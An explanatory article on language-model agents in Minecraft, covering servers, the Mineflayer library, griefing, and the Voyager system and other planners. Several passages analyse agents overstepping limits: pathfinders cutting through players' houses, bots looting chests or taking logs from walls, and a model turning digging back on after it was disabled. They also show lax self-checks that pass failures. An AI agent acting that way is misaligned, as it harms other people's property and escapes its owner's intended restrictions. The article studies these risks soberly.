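# Language-model agents in Minecraft, and the risks of running them in worlds shared with other people

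## What Minecraft is, and how a program plays it

Minecraft is a building and survival game from the Swedish studio Mojang, which Microsoft owns. The full version came out in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Programmers have long written bots for it, which are characters controlled by software. Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have also let large language models play, mostly by having the model write or choose a short program that a bot then runs. Many Minecraft worlds are shared, so even a bot that plays well can damage other people's houses, farms and chests of stored items.

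### The game

The world is made of one-metre cubes, called blocks, of materials such as dirt, stone, wood, ore, water and lava. The game generates new terrain as players explore, out to 30 million blocks in each direction. Players can break almost any block, pick it up and place it somewhere else. A hole remains until someone fills it. Most blocks don't fall when nothing supports them, so if a player removes the bottom block of a tree's trunk, the rest of the tree stays in the air.

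In survival mode a player has to gather everything by hand. Health runs from 0 to 20, and monsters, falls, drowning, fire and hunger all lower it. A full day and night lasts 20 minutes. Monsters appear at night and in dark places, so most players build a shelter early. A character that dies drops whatever it was carrying and reappears at its spawn point, usually where it first entered the world or the last bed it slept in. The dropped items vanish after five minutes.

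In creative mode, players have an unlimited supply of nearly every block, they can fly, almost nothing hurts them, and they break blocks instantly. Worn tools and hunger therefore don't slow a bot down when it builds or demolishes something.

Crafting means combining materials into something more useful. Players turn logs into planks, then planks into sticks and a workbench, where they combine planks and sticks into a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds.

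The game sets no required goal, but the nearest thing to an ending is killing the Ender Dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) divides this task into thirteen steps, each dependent on earlier ones. In outline, the player makes iron tools, then builds an obsidian portal and passes through it into the Nether, an underworld full of lava. There the player must find a fortress and kill monsters called blazes, whose rods can be ground into powder. The player combines this powder with pearls dropped by tall creatures called Endermen to make Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the nearest stronghold when thrown. The stronghold is underground and contains a frame with room for twelve eyes. Filling the frame opens the way to the End, where the dragon lives and ten crystals on stone pillars keep restoring its health.

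### Servers, accounts and operators

When people play together, a program called a server holds the one world they share. Each player connects to the server through a client, the copy of the game on their own machine. The server keeps everyone's changes, so what one player builds on Monday is still there on Friday for another player to enter or knock down. Players talk by typing, and chat messages go to everyone on the server unless they are sent privately.

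Accounts differ in what they may do. PaperMC's *Permissions*, part of the manual for the server software Paper, lists every typed command and whether ordinary players can use it. Ordinary players can ask for help, list who is online, send messages and do a few other minor things. They cannot give themselves items, switch to creative mode, teleport, ban anyone, or use /fill, which changes a whole region of blocks at once. Only operators, the accounts that run the server, can use those commands. Operator status comes in levels from 0 to 4, and according to PaperMC's *server.properties*, a new operator gets level 4 unless the owner has changed the setting. By default, then, an owner who makes a bot an operator just so that it can teleport also gives it access to nearly every other command.

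A player with an ordinary account can still do plenty of harm, since digging needs no command. The server's built-in protection covers a square 33 blocks wide around the spawn point, and it works only if the server has at least one operator. Outside that square, any player in survival mode can break nearly any block. Players can also attack one another by default.

Who pays for a bot's mistakes depends on who else is in the world:

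- **A private test world** contains the experimenter's bots and nobody else. Faldor and colleagues used a sandboxed world of this kind and saved it every five minutes. If a bot burns down a village there, the experimenter loses some time and a save file.
- **A world shared with friends** is often a Realm, which the official Minecraft site describes as a subscription to a personal server. Only people with an invitation can join, and a bot can come in on an invited account. The damage lands on people who agreed to play with each other, though perhaps not with the bot. They do at least know whom to ask about it.
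- **A public server** is open to anyone with an account, as the British children's charity NSPCC points out to parents. Paper's whitelist, which restricts entry to approved players, is off by default. Here a bot's owner can disconnect and leave strangers with the loss.

Those strangers have few places to turn beyond the people running the server. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, cautions that Minecraft may not actively moderate a server even if it is on the official server list. According to Minecraft's guide, anyone who sets up a private server does so at their own risk and without official support. In *Report Players for Griefing*, a post on the game's feedback site, a player complains that the official reporting system has no category for destroyed buildings. The player's made-up name for the culprit refers to two years of lost work. This is a single complaint, but someone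 could plausibly spend two years on a Minecraft build.

### From a line of code to other people's screens

An agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. A scripted bot follows rules that a person wrote in advance, while a model-planned bot uses a language model to pick the next step, or write the next program, during play. Because a language model only turns text into more text, it needs surrounding software, called a harness, to supply observations, tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

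Most of the harnesses relevant here use Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library maintained by the group PrismarineJS. According to its documentation, *Mineflayer*, a bot can join a server with a player's account, dig, build, craft, open chests, fight and chat. The library doesn't include instructions for playing the game, so a script or a model has to supply the order of these actions. Many bots add a pathfinder, a component that works out a route and moves the character along it. Under some settings, the pathfinder digs through whatever is in the way.

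In Faldor and colleagues' harness, the model writes a short program, and a command-line tool sends it to the bot. The tool waits for up to 60 seconds, or longer if the model set a longer limit, and prints the program's output. The model reads this and writes another program. Chat from other players appears in the output of the next program. If someone types "stop, that's my house" while a program is digging, the model may not read the message until the digging is over, unless the program itself was monitoring the chat.

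Suppose the program orders the bot to dig out a single oak log.

1. The program calls Mineflayer's `dig` function with that block as the target. The character turns towards the block and starts on it with whatever tool is in its hand.
2. One of Mineflayer's modules translates the start and the finish of the digging into packets, the small bundles of bytes that clients and servers exchange. A running number goes with them. As the community documentation in wiki.vg's *Protocol* explains, this counter lets a client reconcile what it has already changed in its own copy of the world with what the server accepted.
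3. The server checks whether this player can reach the block and may change it. If so, it deletes the block from the world and drops a log on the ground.
4. The server sends out a block update. In mcpy, a Python library that decodes these packets, the entry for this one specifies that it goes out whenever a block changes within render distance, the range over which a client displays the world.
5. The other players' clients redraw the scene without the log.

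Nearby players can also watch the digging as it happens, but someone who logs in an hour later sees only the gap. Mineflayer's *API* includes an event for a block being broken, and the event identifies the character breaking it.

### What a program can read that a person cannot see

A person playing Minecraft sees only surfaces, but the client on their computer also has data on the blocks behind them. The server sends the client whole chunks, which are columns of the world 16 blocks square, including the inside of every hill. By default, it sends ten chunks in every direction, or about 160 blocks. The ordinary client doesn't draw what lies behind something solid.

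Mineflayer gives a program data about the game world without drawing it. Its `findBlocks` function takes a type of block and returns coordinates, nearest first, within 16 blocks unless the program asks for a wider search. According to PrismarineJS, the search takes milliseconds. The results can include blocks the bot can't see, unless the program filters them with a separate function, `canSeeBlock`. Faldor and colleagues list it as a limitation of their experiment that their agents could read the positions of blocks behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state.

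Human cheats do much the same with modified clients, a practice known as X-ray, and some servers try to stop it. *Configuring Anti-Xray*, by stonar96, describes how Paper can send clients false blocks. The simplest mode replaces ore with plain stone if solid rock covers it on every side, and other modes add decoy ores. The simplest mode leaves ore in cave walls visible, and no mode covers anything above a configured height. On a server with decoys, a bot that relied on its search results would dig towards diamonds that don't exist.

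For the neighbours, though, the extra knowledge of ore probably matters less than the lack of any record of who placed a block. The data for a block gives only its type and its state, such as which way it faces. An oak log in a forest and an oak log in a cabin wall have the same type, and a search for the nearest one returns whichever is closer. A person would recognise the cabin on sight, but a program receives only the log's coordinates and has to look for planks, glass and doors nearby, a check that a programmer has to write or a model has to think of. Mineflayer can read the text on signs, but a sign asking people to leave the wall alone has no effect on a program that never looks at signs.

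### Griefing, side effects and intent

Griefing is destroying, altering or stealing what other players have built or collected, against their wishes or the server's rules. Definitions vary. The Minecraft Wiki defines it by its effect on people, as "the act of irritating and angering people" through destruction, construction or social engineering. MinecraftOnline, a public server, says that other servers have their own definitions but that all of them include damage to other players' work. The rule in NostalgiaCraft Wiki's *Griefing/Build Destruction* bans destroying another player's build by any method, including mining, whatever the motive. It also bans deliberate additions that the builder did not approve, and killing pets or villagers that belong to a build.

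The definition of griefing matters more for bots than for people. A bot that chops down a porch post while collecting wood has no intent to anger anyone, so someone who thinks of griefing as a kind of bullying might not count it. Under NostalgiaCraft's rule, it is griefing because the porch was damaged.

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not call for and that others may mind. If a player asks a bot for ten logs and the bot cuts through a garden wall on its way to the trees, the hole in the wall is a side effect. The missing porch post is also a side effect, because the task called for wood but not for wood from the porch. The bot's owner may see the hole in the wall as a side effect, while the server's moderators may see it as griefing.

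It is hard to work out afterwards why a block is missing, because the game has only one way to break a block by hand. WiseHosting, a company that rents out servers, observes that the mechanism works identically on raw stone and on somebody's house. A miner, a homeowner widening a doorway and a vandal all send the same packets. Players don't cause all the damage either, since creepers explode and Endermen carry blocks away. Moderators have to judge from who built the structure, whether the builder agreed to the change, how much is gone and what the suspect did next.

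The moderation guide in Mine in Abyss' *Grief* shows how one server tries to handle griefing consistently. For a minor case, players get a warning to be more careful around other players' builds. For a first major offence that might be a misunderstanding, they get a temporary ban, starting at one to three days. Obvious malice, with enough evidence, leads to a permanent ban.

A bot can leave better evidence of what it was trying to do than a person does, if its owner keeps the records. Faldor and colleagues stored every program their agents ran, along with its output. A program that finds the nearest oak log and digs it out is good evidence that the bot was trying to get wood, but it doesn't show whether the model considered that the log might be part of a house. If the log was a post in someone's porch, the porch's owner can see that the post is missing but has no access to the program.

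## Getting wood in three ways: a script, a trained network and a language model

Suppose a player asks a bot to bring back ten logs. The bot is at the edge of a village where some players have moved into the wooden houses, and the nearest trees are a short walk away. The bot's developer could have scripted every step, trained a neural network on gameplay, or left the planning to a language model.

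The village matters because its houses contain logs. Minecraft generates villages automatically, and those in the plains have houses built partly from oak logs. The Minecraft Wiki's list of materials for one small village house includes 16 logs, so a bot could get all ten logs it was asked for from that house alone.

### A script that takes the nearest log

A scripted bot needs only a few lines for this job:

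```
repeat until the bot is carrying ten logs:
    find the nearest log within 32 blocks
    if there is none, tell the player and stop
    walk to it
    dig it out
    pick up the log that drops
walk back to the player
```

Real scripts can be about this short. The example in *mineflayer-collectblock*, an add-on for gathering blocks, finds a grass block within 64 blocks, collects it and starts again. It has no target number, so it keeps going until it runs out of grass or hits an error.

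Because the search considers only block type and distance, the bot takes a house's corner post five blocks away before a tree twelve blocks away. It is then standing next to the house, so the next-nearest log is probably in the same wall. It could easily take all ten logs from one building.

The way a script searches can make this worse. An example in Tessl's *world interaction*, a page of Mineflayer documentation, accepts any block whose name contains "log". That includes stripped logs, which players make by using an axe on ordinary ones. Trees don't contain stripped logs, but some village houses do. A script that searched for exactly `oak_log` would at least skip them.

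The author can exclude houses by telling the script to skip any log inside a box of coordinates around the village, but this protects only the houses the author knew about. Another option is to accept a log only if leaves are nearby, which works for most trees but fails for a cabin under low branches. Both take a few extra lines of code, and the author has to think of the houses before the bot starts.

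### What the pathfinder breaks on the way

Even a bot that takes logs only from trees may damage a house while walking to them. Its pathfinder uses A*, a standard search method that adds up a penalty for each step and looks for a route to the target with a low total. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer-pathfinder* documentation, as of August 2025, lists the setting `canDig` as on by default, so the bot can plan routes through solid blocks. Breaking a block adds to the total, but so does every extra step of a detour. If a house stands between the bot and the trees, the route with the lowest total may go through the wall.

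A bot in a house with the door shut will probably dig its way out, because `canOpenDoors` is off by default. Despite its name, the setting is for fence gates, and the documentation calls it "unreliable and known to be buggy".

Some defaults do limit the damage. The pathfinder won't break chests, blocks that touch water or lava, or blocks with sand or gravel resting on them. These rules prevent floods and cave-ins, but they don't cover ordinary walls and windows. For those, *Mineflayer-pathfinder* offers three settings:

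- **`canDig = false`** stops the pathfinder from breaking anything. The bot may then find no route at all, for example out of a deep pit.
- **`blocksCantBreak`** is a set of block types that the pathfinder must leave alone. Adding glass would save the windows. Adding stone would save stone walls, but the bot could no longer tunnel through a hill.
- **`exclusionAreasBreak`** holds functions that put an extra cost on breaking particular blocks. A cost of 100 rules a block out, so a function that returns 100 for every block inside a house's coordinates protects the whole house.

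The pathfinder also places blocks, for instance to climb by building a pillar under the bot. Unless the script removes the pillar, it may remain beside another player's house. The setting `exclusionAreasPlace` stops the pathfinder from placing blocks in chosen areas.

These settings only affect how the bot gets from one place to another. `canDig = false` doesn't stop the script itself from digging a log out of the wall with Mineflayer's `dig` function. The ten-logs script therefore needs to protect the houses in both the search for logs and the pathfinder.

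### Networks that learn from video, reward and play

A trained policy is a neural network that turns observations directly into actions. Its behaviour depends on its training, and nobody writes out steps such as "find a log", so there is no line of code where a programmer could exclude logs that are part of a house.

Even one log is hard to get for a network that uses a mouse and keyboard. The networks in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) act 20 times a second. Breaking a log by hand takes three seconds, or 60 attack actions in a row. If an untrained network attacks at random half of the time, its chance of completing all 60 is one in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about one in a billion billion. A network that learned only from rewards would therefore almost never get its first reward.

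The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, used online videos to get past this problem. Videos of Minecraft are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. The team dealt with this in stages:

1. They paid people to play and recorded their keys and mouse movements, which gave them about 2,000 hours of labelled play.
2. They trained a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. On new recordings, it got 90.6% of keypresses right.
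3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video.
4. They trained a second network on those videos to predict a player's next action from past frames alone.

The second network could already chop down trees. The team then trained a smaller version further, first on videos of the early game and then with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This version made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal.

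Nobody can ask this network for ten logs, because it takes no instructions. It continues the kind of play it has learned, although early experiments with video captions made it slightly steerable. Its owner could train it again with a reward for every log, but a simple reward would be the same for a log from a wall as for one from a tree.

The videos are unlikely to teach the network to leave houses alone, because players often loot the villages that the game generates. Baker and colleagues found that their network took rare items from village chests. After extra training on people building houses, it was "more frequently raiding villages". This was harmless in test worlds, but the same habit would be a problem in a village where players live.

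*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, learning from reward with no human videos to imitate. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues explain in the *Nature* version, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, that Dreamer builds a model of its environment and improves by using it to simulate what might happen next. Building that model still takes a lot of real play. Scientific American (2025) reported Hafner's estimate that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. On a shared server, that trial and error would take place among other people's buildings.

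A later version, Dreamer 4, avoids this by practising inside its own simulation of the game, where it can't damage anybody's house. That doesn't show how it would behave on a real server. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data.

SIMA 2 comes closest to getting wood on request. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small language model that also accepts images, on recordings of people playing 3D games, and then with rewards for completing tasks. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction, and produces keypresses and mouse movements. Minecraft was not among its training games, but it completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, including collecting logs, while its predecessor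 completed tasks in two.

SIMA 2 works from the screen image, which shows the wall when a log is part of one. In another demonstration, the team told it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", and it picked out the red house, so it can recognise at least some houses. It might still take logs from them, because a test for collecting logs that checks only whether the agent has the item would also pass a log taken from a wall.

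Another of the team's experiments suggests a way to train for more careful behaviour. SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and a Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The score rewarded completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. In Minecraft, a score like this could penalise knocking a hole in a wall on the way to a tree. It might do less to stop the agent from taking a log from the wall, because the agent could mistake that for a necessary action.

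The SIMA Team also tried Gemini models without the gameplay training. Across ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. A language model that knows a lot about Minecraft may still be poor at steering with a mouse, which helps explain why so many people give their models Mineflayer instead.

### A language model that works from text

A model-planned bot with Mineflayer usually receives a written description of its surroundings. For the ten logs, it might look like this invented example:

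```
Position: 112, 64, -38   Health: 20   Inventory: empty
Blocks nearby: grass, oak_planks, glass_pane, oak_door, oak_log
Players nearby: Anna
Nearest oak_log: 117, 65, -41
```

The model can infer from the planks, glass and door that the blocks are probably part of a house, and from the nearby player that somebody may live there. It has learned from ordinary text that people mind when strangers take their houses apart, so no one has to write a rule about it in advance, as they would for a script.

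However, the description doesn't show that the log is part of the house. It gives the log's coordinates but not those of the planks, so the log could equally belong to a tree in the garden. Some tools give the model even less. The code for *find block*, listed in Glama's directory of tools for language models, returns one sentence with the block's type and coordinates, which on its own gives the model no evidence of a wall.

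The model can get more information, though. It could write a short program that lists the blocks around the log, then look for leaves above it or planks beside it. It could send Anna a chat message asking whether the house is hers. Some harnesses let the model take a screenshot, which would probably show whether the log is part of a tree or a house. These checks all depend on the model detecting a possible problem, and "nearest oak_log" gives no sign of one.

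Faldor and colleagues instructed their Gemini agents to verify the result of each action. In the ten-logs task, the obvious check is to count the logs in the bot's inventory, but the count would be ten whether the logs came from a forest or from Anna's wall.

The model can read an error and try again, which also gives it more ways to do harm. If the pathfinder can't find a route with digging turned off, a script reports the failure and stops. A model that writes its own code can turn digging back on, perhaps without accounting for why it was off. If there are no trees in range, it might look in chests. In villages in the taiga, a cold spruce forest, the chests in houses often contain spruce logs, but a player living there would probably count taking them as theft. The script above would never open a chest, because its author didn't include that step.

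### How the three compare

| | Scripted bot | Trained policy | Model-planned bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | High, for anyone who knows the code and the map | Low for any one attempt, though tests give success rates | Moderate: the goal is known, but the plan isn't until the model writes it |
| **Repeatability** | Nearly the same result in the same world | Varies between attempts | The model may write a different program each time |
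| **Adaptation** | Only to cases the author foresaw | To situations similar to its training, and sometimes to new games | Can read an error, change the plan or ask someone |
| **Speed** | As fast as the game allows | As fast as the network can press keys | Fast while a program runs, with pauses for the model |
| **Cost** | Almost nothing to run | Expensive to train | The owner pays for every call to the model |
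| **Ease of audit** | Anyone who can program can read it beforehand | People can watch recordings, but the network's weights explain little | People can read the programs and their output, if someone keeps them |

A trained network needs a lot of computing before it can play, while a language model has to be paid for during play. Baker and colleagues trained their main network for about nine days on 720 graphics processors, before any of the reward training. Faldor and colleagues trained nothing for Minecraft, but they estimated that model calls for their four players cost about $520 in just over 27 hours, or a little under $5 per player per hour. A script for collecting ten logs runs on an ordinary computer and takes perhaps an afternoon to write.

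Speed matters less for gathering ten logs than for fighting. In Faldor and colleagues' run, the median program took 33.5 seconds, and each player had a program running about 40% of the time. The agents spent the rest of the time reading results, thinking and writing more code. A scripted bot doesn't need those pauses, so it would probably finish first, whether it was cutting down trees or taking the house apart.

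The script's clearest advantage is that it is easy to audit. A server owner can read the ten-logs script once, notice that it doesn't check for houses, and refuse to allow it. A language model's programs are readable too, but there are far more of them. The four Gemini players wrote 2,783 programs, or about one every 35 seconds. Someone approving each one before it ran would have to keep up that pace for more than a day. In practice, people are more likely to read them after something has gone wrong.

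### Most bots combine these methods

In most working language-model bots, the model chooses what to do and ordinary code moves the character. The Gemini players' programs could call the same pathfinder as a scripted bot. Voyager, an earlier system, saves programs that work to reuse them later. SIMA 2 can work in a similar way, with a trained network in place of the script. Gemini Pro, a larger model, watches the recent video and gives SIMA 2 instructions in plain language.

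*Golem* (2026), an open-source program in which Anthropic's Claude models play Minecraft alongside people, divides the work further. In version 0.1.0, from May 2026, three models cover four roles by default:

- **Claude Haiku 4.5** monitors events and decides whether the main player model needs to wake up. A hissing creeper is a reason to wake it, but wheat growing slightly taller isn't.
- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** makes the decisions during play. It also has a separate role as the writer of the bot's journal, which carries over to the next session.
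- **Claude Opus 4.7** gives advice when the player model asks for help with a harder problem.

The player model picks from 41 tools, and a separate Mineflayer program carries out the actions in the game, so none of these models moves the character directly. The tools range from simple ones such as `dig_block` to ones such as `harvest_block` that combine several steps. The `gather` tool can run in the background for up to ten minutes. The model receives a written description that covers 16 blocks around the character by default, and it can also take a screenshot.

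If Sonnet calls `gather` for ten oak logs, code then chooses which ten. If that code picks the nearest, the bot will start on the wall of the house, even if Sonnet saw the house in a screenshot a minute earlier and would have avoided it. If Anna protests in chat, Haiku may decide whether her message warrants running Sonnet.

Damage can come from either layer. The model can choose a bad target, for example by calling `clear_area` on a patch of ground that includes somebody's shed, and the code then carries out the call. Or the model can choose a good target, such as an oak tree in the forest, and the pathfinder can cut through a house to reach it.

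The owner has to fix these problems separately. Telling the model to respect other people's houses doesn't change the pathfinder's settings, and none of Golem's 41 tools lets the model change them either. Turning off `canDig` would stop the pathfinder from cutting through walls, but the model could still use `dig_block` on one.

A log of tool calls helps to show which layer broke a window. If the log contains a `dig_block` call with the window's coordinates, the model chose to break that block, though it may not have known it was a window. If the log contains only `navigate_to` and the window broke along the way, the pathfinder is the likelier cause. This distinction matters for the windows that a bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke on a shared server in 2024.

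## Voyager: a language model that writes and stores its own skills (2023)

Voyager, released in May 2023, is a model-planned bot that sets its own tasks, writes a program for each one and keeps the programs that work. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it by connecting Mineflayer to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. They didn't train GPT-4 on the game. The bot stored what it learned during play outside the model, as JavaScript in a collection the researchers call a skill library.

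Voyager was slow and limited by the standards of 2026, but people still learn from its design. *Hands-on LLM-based Agents* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses Voyager to teach a general audience how agents plan, use tools and remember.

### How the loop works

Voyager repeats six steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a written description of the bot's situation and a list of the tasks it has completed or failed so far. It proposes one new task. The researchers call this the automatic curriculum.
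2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a rough suggestion for how to do the task. Voyager uses this to look up the five most relevant programs in the skill library.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can call those five programs, as well as ready-made functions for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting.
4. Mineflayer runs the function in the game. Voyager collects any error messages, along with progress messages that the code posts in the game's chat.
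5. A separate call to GPT-4 compares the task with the bot's state afterwards and judges whether the bot succeeded. If it didn't, GPT-4 suggests what to do differently. This is self-verification.
6. If the bot succeeded, Voyager stores the function as a new skill. Otherwise GPT-4 revises the code, up to four attempts in total. After a fourth failure the task goes on the failed list, and the curriculum may return to it later.

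The overall goal in the curriculum prompt is to "discover as many diverse things as possible". GPT-4 has to pick a new task that isn't too hard and state it in a fixed form, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". At first it receives only basic facts, such as the bot's tools, position and nearby blocks. Voyager adds the type of terrain after 10 completed tasks, and health and hunger after 15.

The researchers told GPT-4 not to propose tasks that involved building, placing, planting or trading, because it couldn't reliably check the results from a text description. For example, the description might not show whether the bot had put four torches in the right places. The researchers also told GPT-4 never to propose digging a shelter, even at night, because they wanted the bot to keep exploring.

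The feedback is often specific enough for GPT-4 to fix the code. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe". The game has no such item, so the program stopped with an error, and the next version made a wooden axe out of acacia planks. In another, GPT-4 received a chat message saying that the bot needed two more planks to make sticks, and it added lines to get the planks.

GPT-4's instructions also limit searches to 32 blocks, with the remark "Do not cheat." The results can still include hidden ore.

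### How one skill gets into the library

One skill that Wang and colleagues print in full is `smeltFiveRawIron`, which turns raw iron into ingots. They don't print its earlier drafts, so the following is a reconstruction from their prompts.

Suppose the bot has just mined some iron and is also carrying coal and cobblestone. GPT-4 proposes the task "Smelt 5 raw iron". GPT-3.5's suggestion mentions a furnace, so the search of the library returns `craftFurnace`, a skill from an earlier task. GPT-4 then writes a function that does roughly this:

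```
if there is no furnace in the inventory:
    run craftFurnace
find an empty block next to the bot
place the furnace there
smelt 5 raw iron, with coal as fuel
announce "5 raw iron smelted"
```

Each piece takes 12 seconds in the furnace, so the program needs about a minute. Afterwards GPT-4 checks the inventory, finds five iron ingots and reports success.

To store the program, Voyager has GPT-3.5 describe in a few sentences what the program does. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager can later use the embedding to find the program.

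Later, GPT-4 might propose crafting an iron pickaxe, which takes three ingots. A suggestion that mentions smelting iron would have an embedding close to that of `smeltFiveRawIron`, so Voyager would include that program in the next prompt. GPT-4 could then call it in one line without working out how to use the furnace again. In a test of 309 lookups, the relevant skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

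GPT-4 didn't follow its instructions to write general-purpose functions that check for the materials they need. This function always smelts exactly five pieces and never checks whether the bot has any iron or coal. It presumably passed because the bot had both at the time. Code for another task could call it with no coal in the inventory, and GPT-4 would have to work out why a verified skill had stopped working.

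### What Voyager achieved

No language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification, so the researchers adapted three general ones for comparison. ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into smaller ones. All three used GPT-4 and were given the task "explore the world and get as many items as possible".

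Each agent had three trials of up to 160 prompting iterations, each a round of writing and running code. The item counts in the table come from the lists Wang and colleagues published for each trial. The tool columns give the average number of iterations before the agent made its first tool of that kind.

| | Different items in each trial | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
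| **ReAct** | 4, 4, 2 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| **Reflexion** | 5, 5, 5 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| **AutoGPT** | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| **Voyager** | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one trial of three |

Voyager averaged 63 items, which the researchers report is 3.3 times as many as its nearest competitor. Voyager's worst trial produced more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best, so the result looks reliable despite the small number of trials.

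The paper's best-known figure, that Voyager was up to 15.3 times faster, is less reliable. It comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 iterations for a wooden tool by Voyager's six. But AutoGPT's results varied widely (92 ± 72), and one of its three item lists contains no tools. A single slow run probably accounts for much of the ratio. The advantage was smaller for stone tools (8.5 times) and iron tools (6.4 times). These figures count rounds of code, which may not match the time or money each agent used.

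Voyager travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. The researchers mapped this by marking each place where an agent queried GPT-4 and drawing the smallest circle around the marks. The figure therefore seems to reflect how widely an agent ranged, and walking back and forth would add little to it. One Voyager run passed through 12 kinds of terrain, from ocean to frozen peaks, while the other agents often stayed in one area.

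The researchers then tested whether the skills were useful in a new world. They emptied the bot's inventory and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT each had three attempts at each item, with a limit of 50 iterations. Voyager succeeded every time, in about 20 iterations on average, and the other three agents never did.

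Without its skill library, Voyager still completed 11 of these 12 attempts but took longer, at 26 to 36 iterations depending on the task. The library therefore mostly saved time on these four tasks. It also helped AutoGPT, which succeeded in four of 12 attempts when it could use Voyager's stored programs.

### Which parts mattered

AutoGPT lacked several of Voyager's parts, including the curriculum, the library and self-verification, so comparing the two doesn't show which part made the difference. The researchers therefore also removed or replaced Voyager's parts one at a time and counted the items it found.

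Replacing the curriculum with a random one cut the number of different kinds of items obtained by 93%, the largest drop reported. The random version picked each target from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, and many came up before the bot had the tools to get them. A ten-step list written by a person also did worse than GPT-4's curriculum, although the test was slightly unfair because the list was a route to a single diamond, while the score counted different kinds of items.

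Without self-verification, the count fell by 73%. That version could not detect when a task was finished, so it used four rounds on every task, even the easy ones. With 160 rounds available, it could attempt at most 40 tasks.

With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Without the skill library, it made early progress but levelled off when tasks depended more on earlier work. Leaving out the chat messages or the error messages also lowered the number of items found, though Wang and colleagues show these results only on a graph.

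### Limits that the researchers reported

GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5, and the researchers found no cheaper model that could write good enough code. Even GPT-4 sometimes failed to produce a working program in four attempts.

Voyager's curriculum also sometimes called for items that didn't exist in the game, such as a copper sword or a copper chestplate, which Mojang added only in 2025. When writing code, GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn, as furnace fuel, and it called functions that weren't available. The researchers expected better models to solve these problems.

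Self-verification could reject a real success. On one occasion GPT-4 didn't recognise that a piece of string in the inventory meant the bot had killed a spider.

GPT-4's check could probably accept a failure as well. One stored program is supposed to mine ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, but it searches for cobbled deepslate itself, which is rare in natural terrain. The ordinary stone at that depth is plain deepslate, which drops cobbled deepslate when mined. The program reports that it has mined ten whether or not it found any. GPT-4 receives only the final inventory, so the program may have passed because the bot was already carrying ten from earlier digging.

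Voyager couldn't use images, because the version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text. This meant it couldn't tell whether a wall was crooked or a roof had a hole in it, but it built a house and a portal to the Nether with human help. Sometimes people looked at the building and told GPT-4 what to correct, and other times they divided the job into small steps.

### Nobody else lived in the world

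The experiments measured items, distance and progress, and involved no other players who could have lost anything. MineDojo, the project that publishes Voyager's code, instructs users to start Voyager in a new single-player world with cheats allowed.

The set-up also protected the bot from most of its own mistakes. If the bot died, the software brought it back nearby with its inventory intact. It also paused the game while GPT-4 was writing code. On a shared server, the other players would either have to freeze too or carry on while the bot stood still.

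Several of Voyager's instructions would cause trouble around other people. The curriculum prompt encourages GPT-4 to have the bot open any chest it hasn't opened before. This is a good way to discover items in a new world, but most chests on a shared server belong to somebody. The hunting function targets the nearest animal of the requested type within 32 blocks. All three of Voyager's item lists include mutton, and the code would treat a sheep in a farmer's pen the same as a wild one.

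The prompt for self-verification also includes the rule "Exceeding the task requirements is also considered a success". A bot that needed three logs would therefore pass even if it tore down a whole cabin to get them. Voyager would then save the program as a working skill, with no record of where the wood came from, and GPT-4 could use it again in another village.

Wang and colleagues describe Minecraft as "a safe and harmless 3D video game environment", which was reasonable for a world that nobody else used. They warn that applying the method to physical robots would require added safety constraints, but they don't discuss shared servers. Running model-written code can also endanger the owner's computer. The developers of Mindcraft, another bot project, try to contain this risk with a sandbox.

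### Other planners of the period

Several other teams built Minecraft planners at around the same time, and they tried different ways to help a language model through long tasks:

- **DEPS** (February 2023) has the model explain why a plan failed before it writes a new one, and uses a trained network to choose whichever available subgoal looks quickest. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, report an average success rate of 48.56% on 71 tasks, compared with 25.77% for the best of the other planners they tested. It got a diamond in only 0.59% of ten-minute games.
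- **Ghost in the Minecraft** (May 2023) breaks an item down into a tree of ingredients and tools, using recipes and a Minecraft wiki, and leaves the actions to hand-written scripts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost in the Minecraft*, report that it got a diamond in 67.5% of ten-minute games. It also obtained all 262 items on their list at least once, though the list left out anything that required trading with villagers or opening treasure chests.
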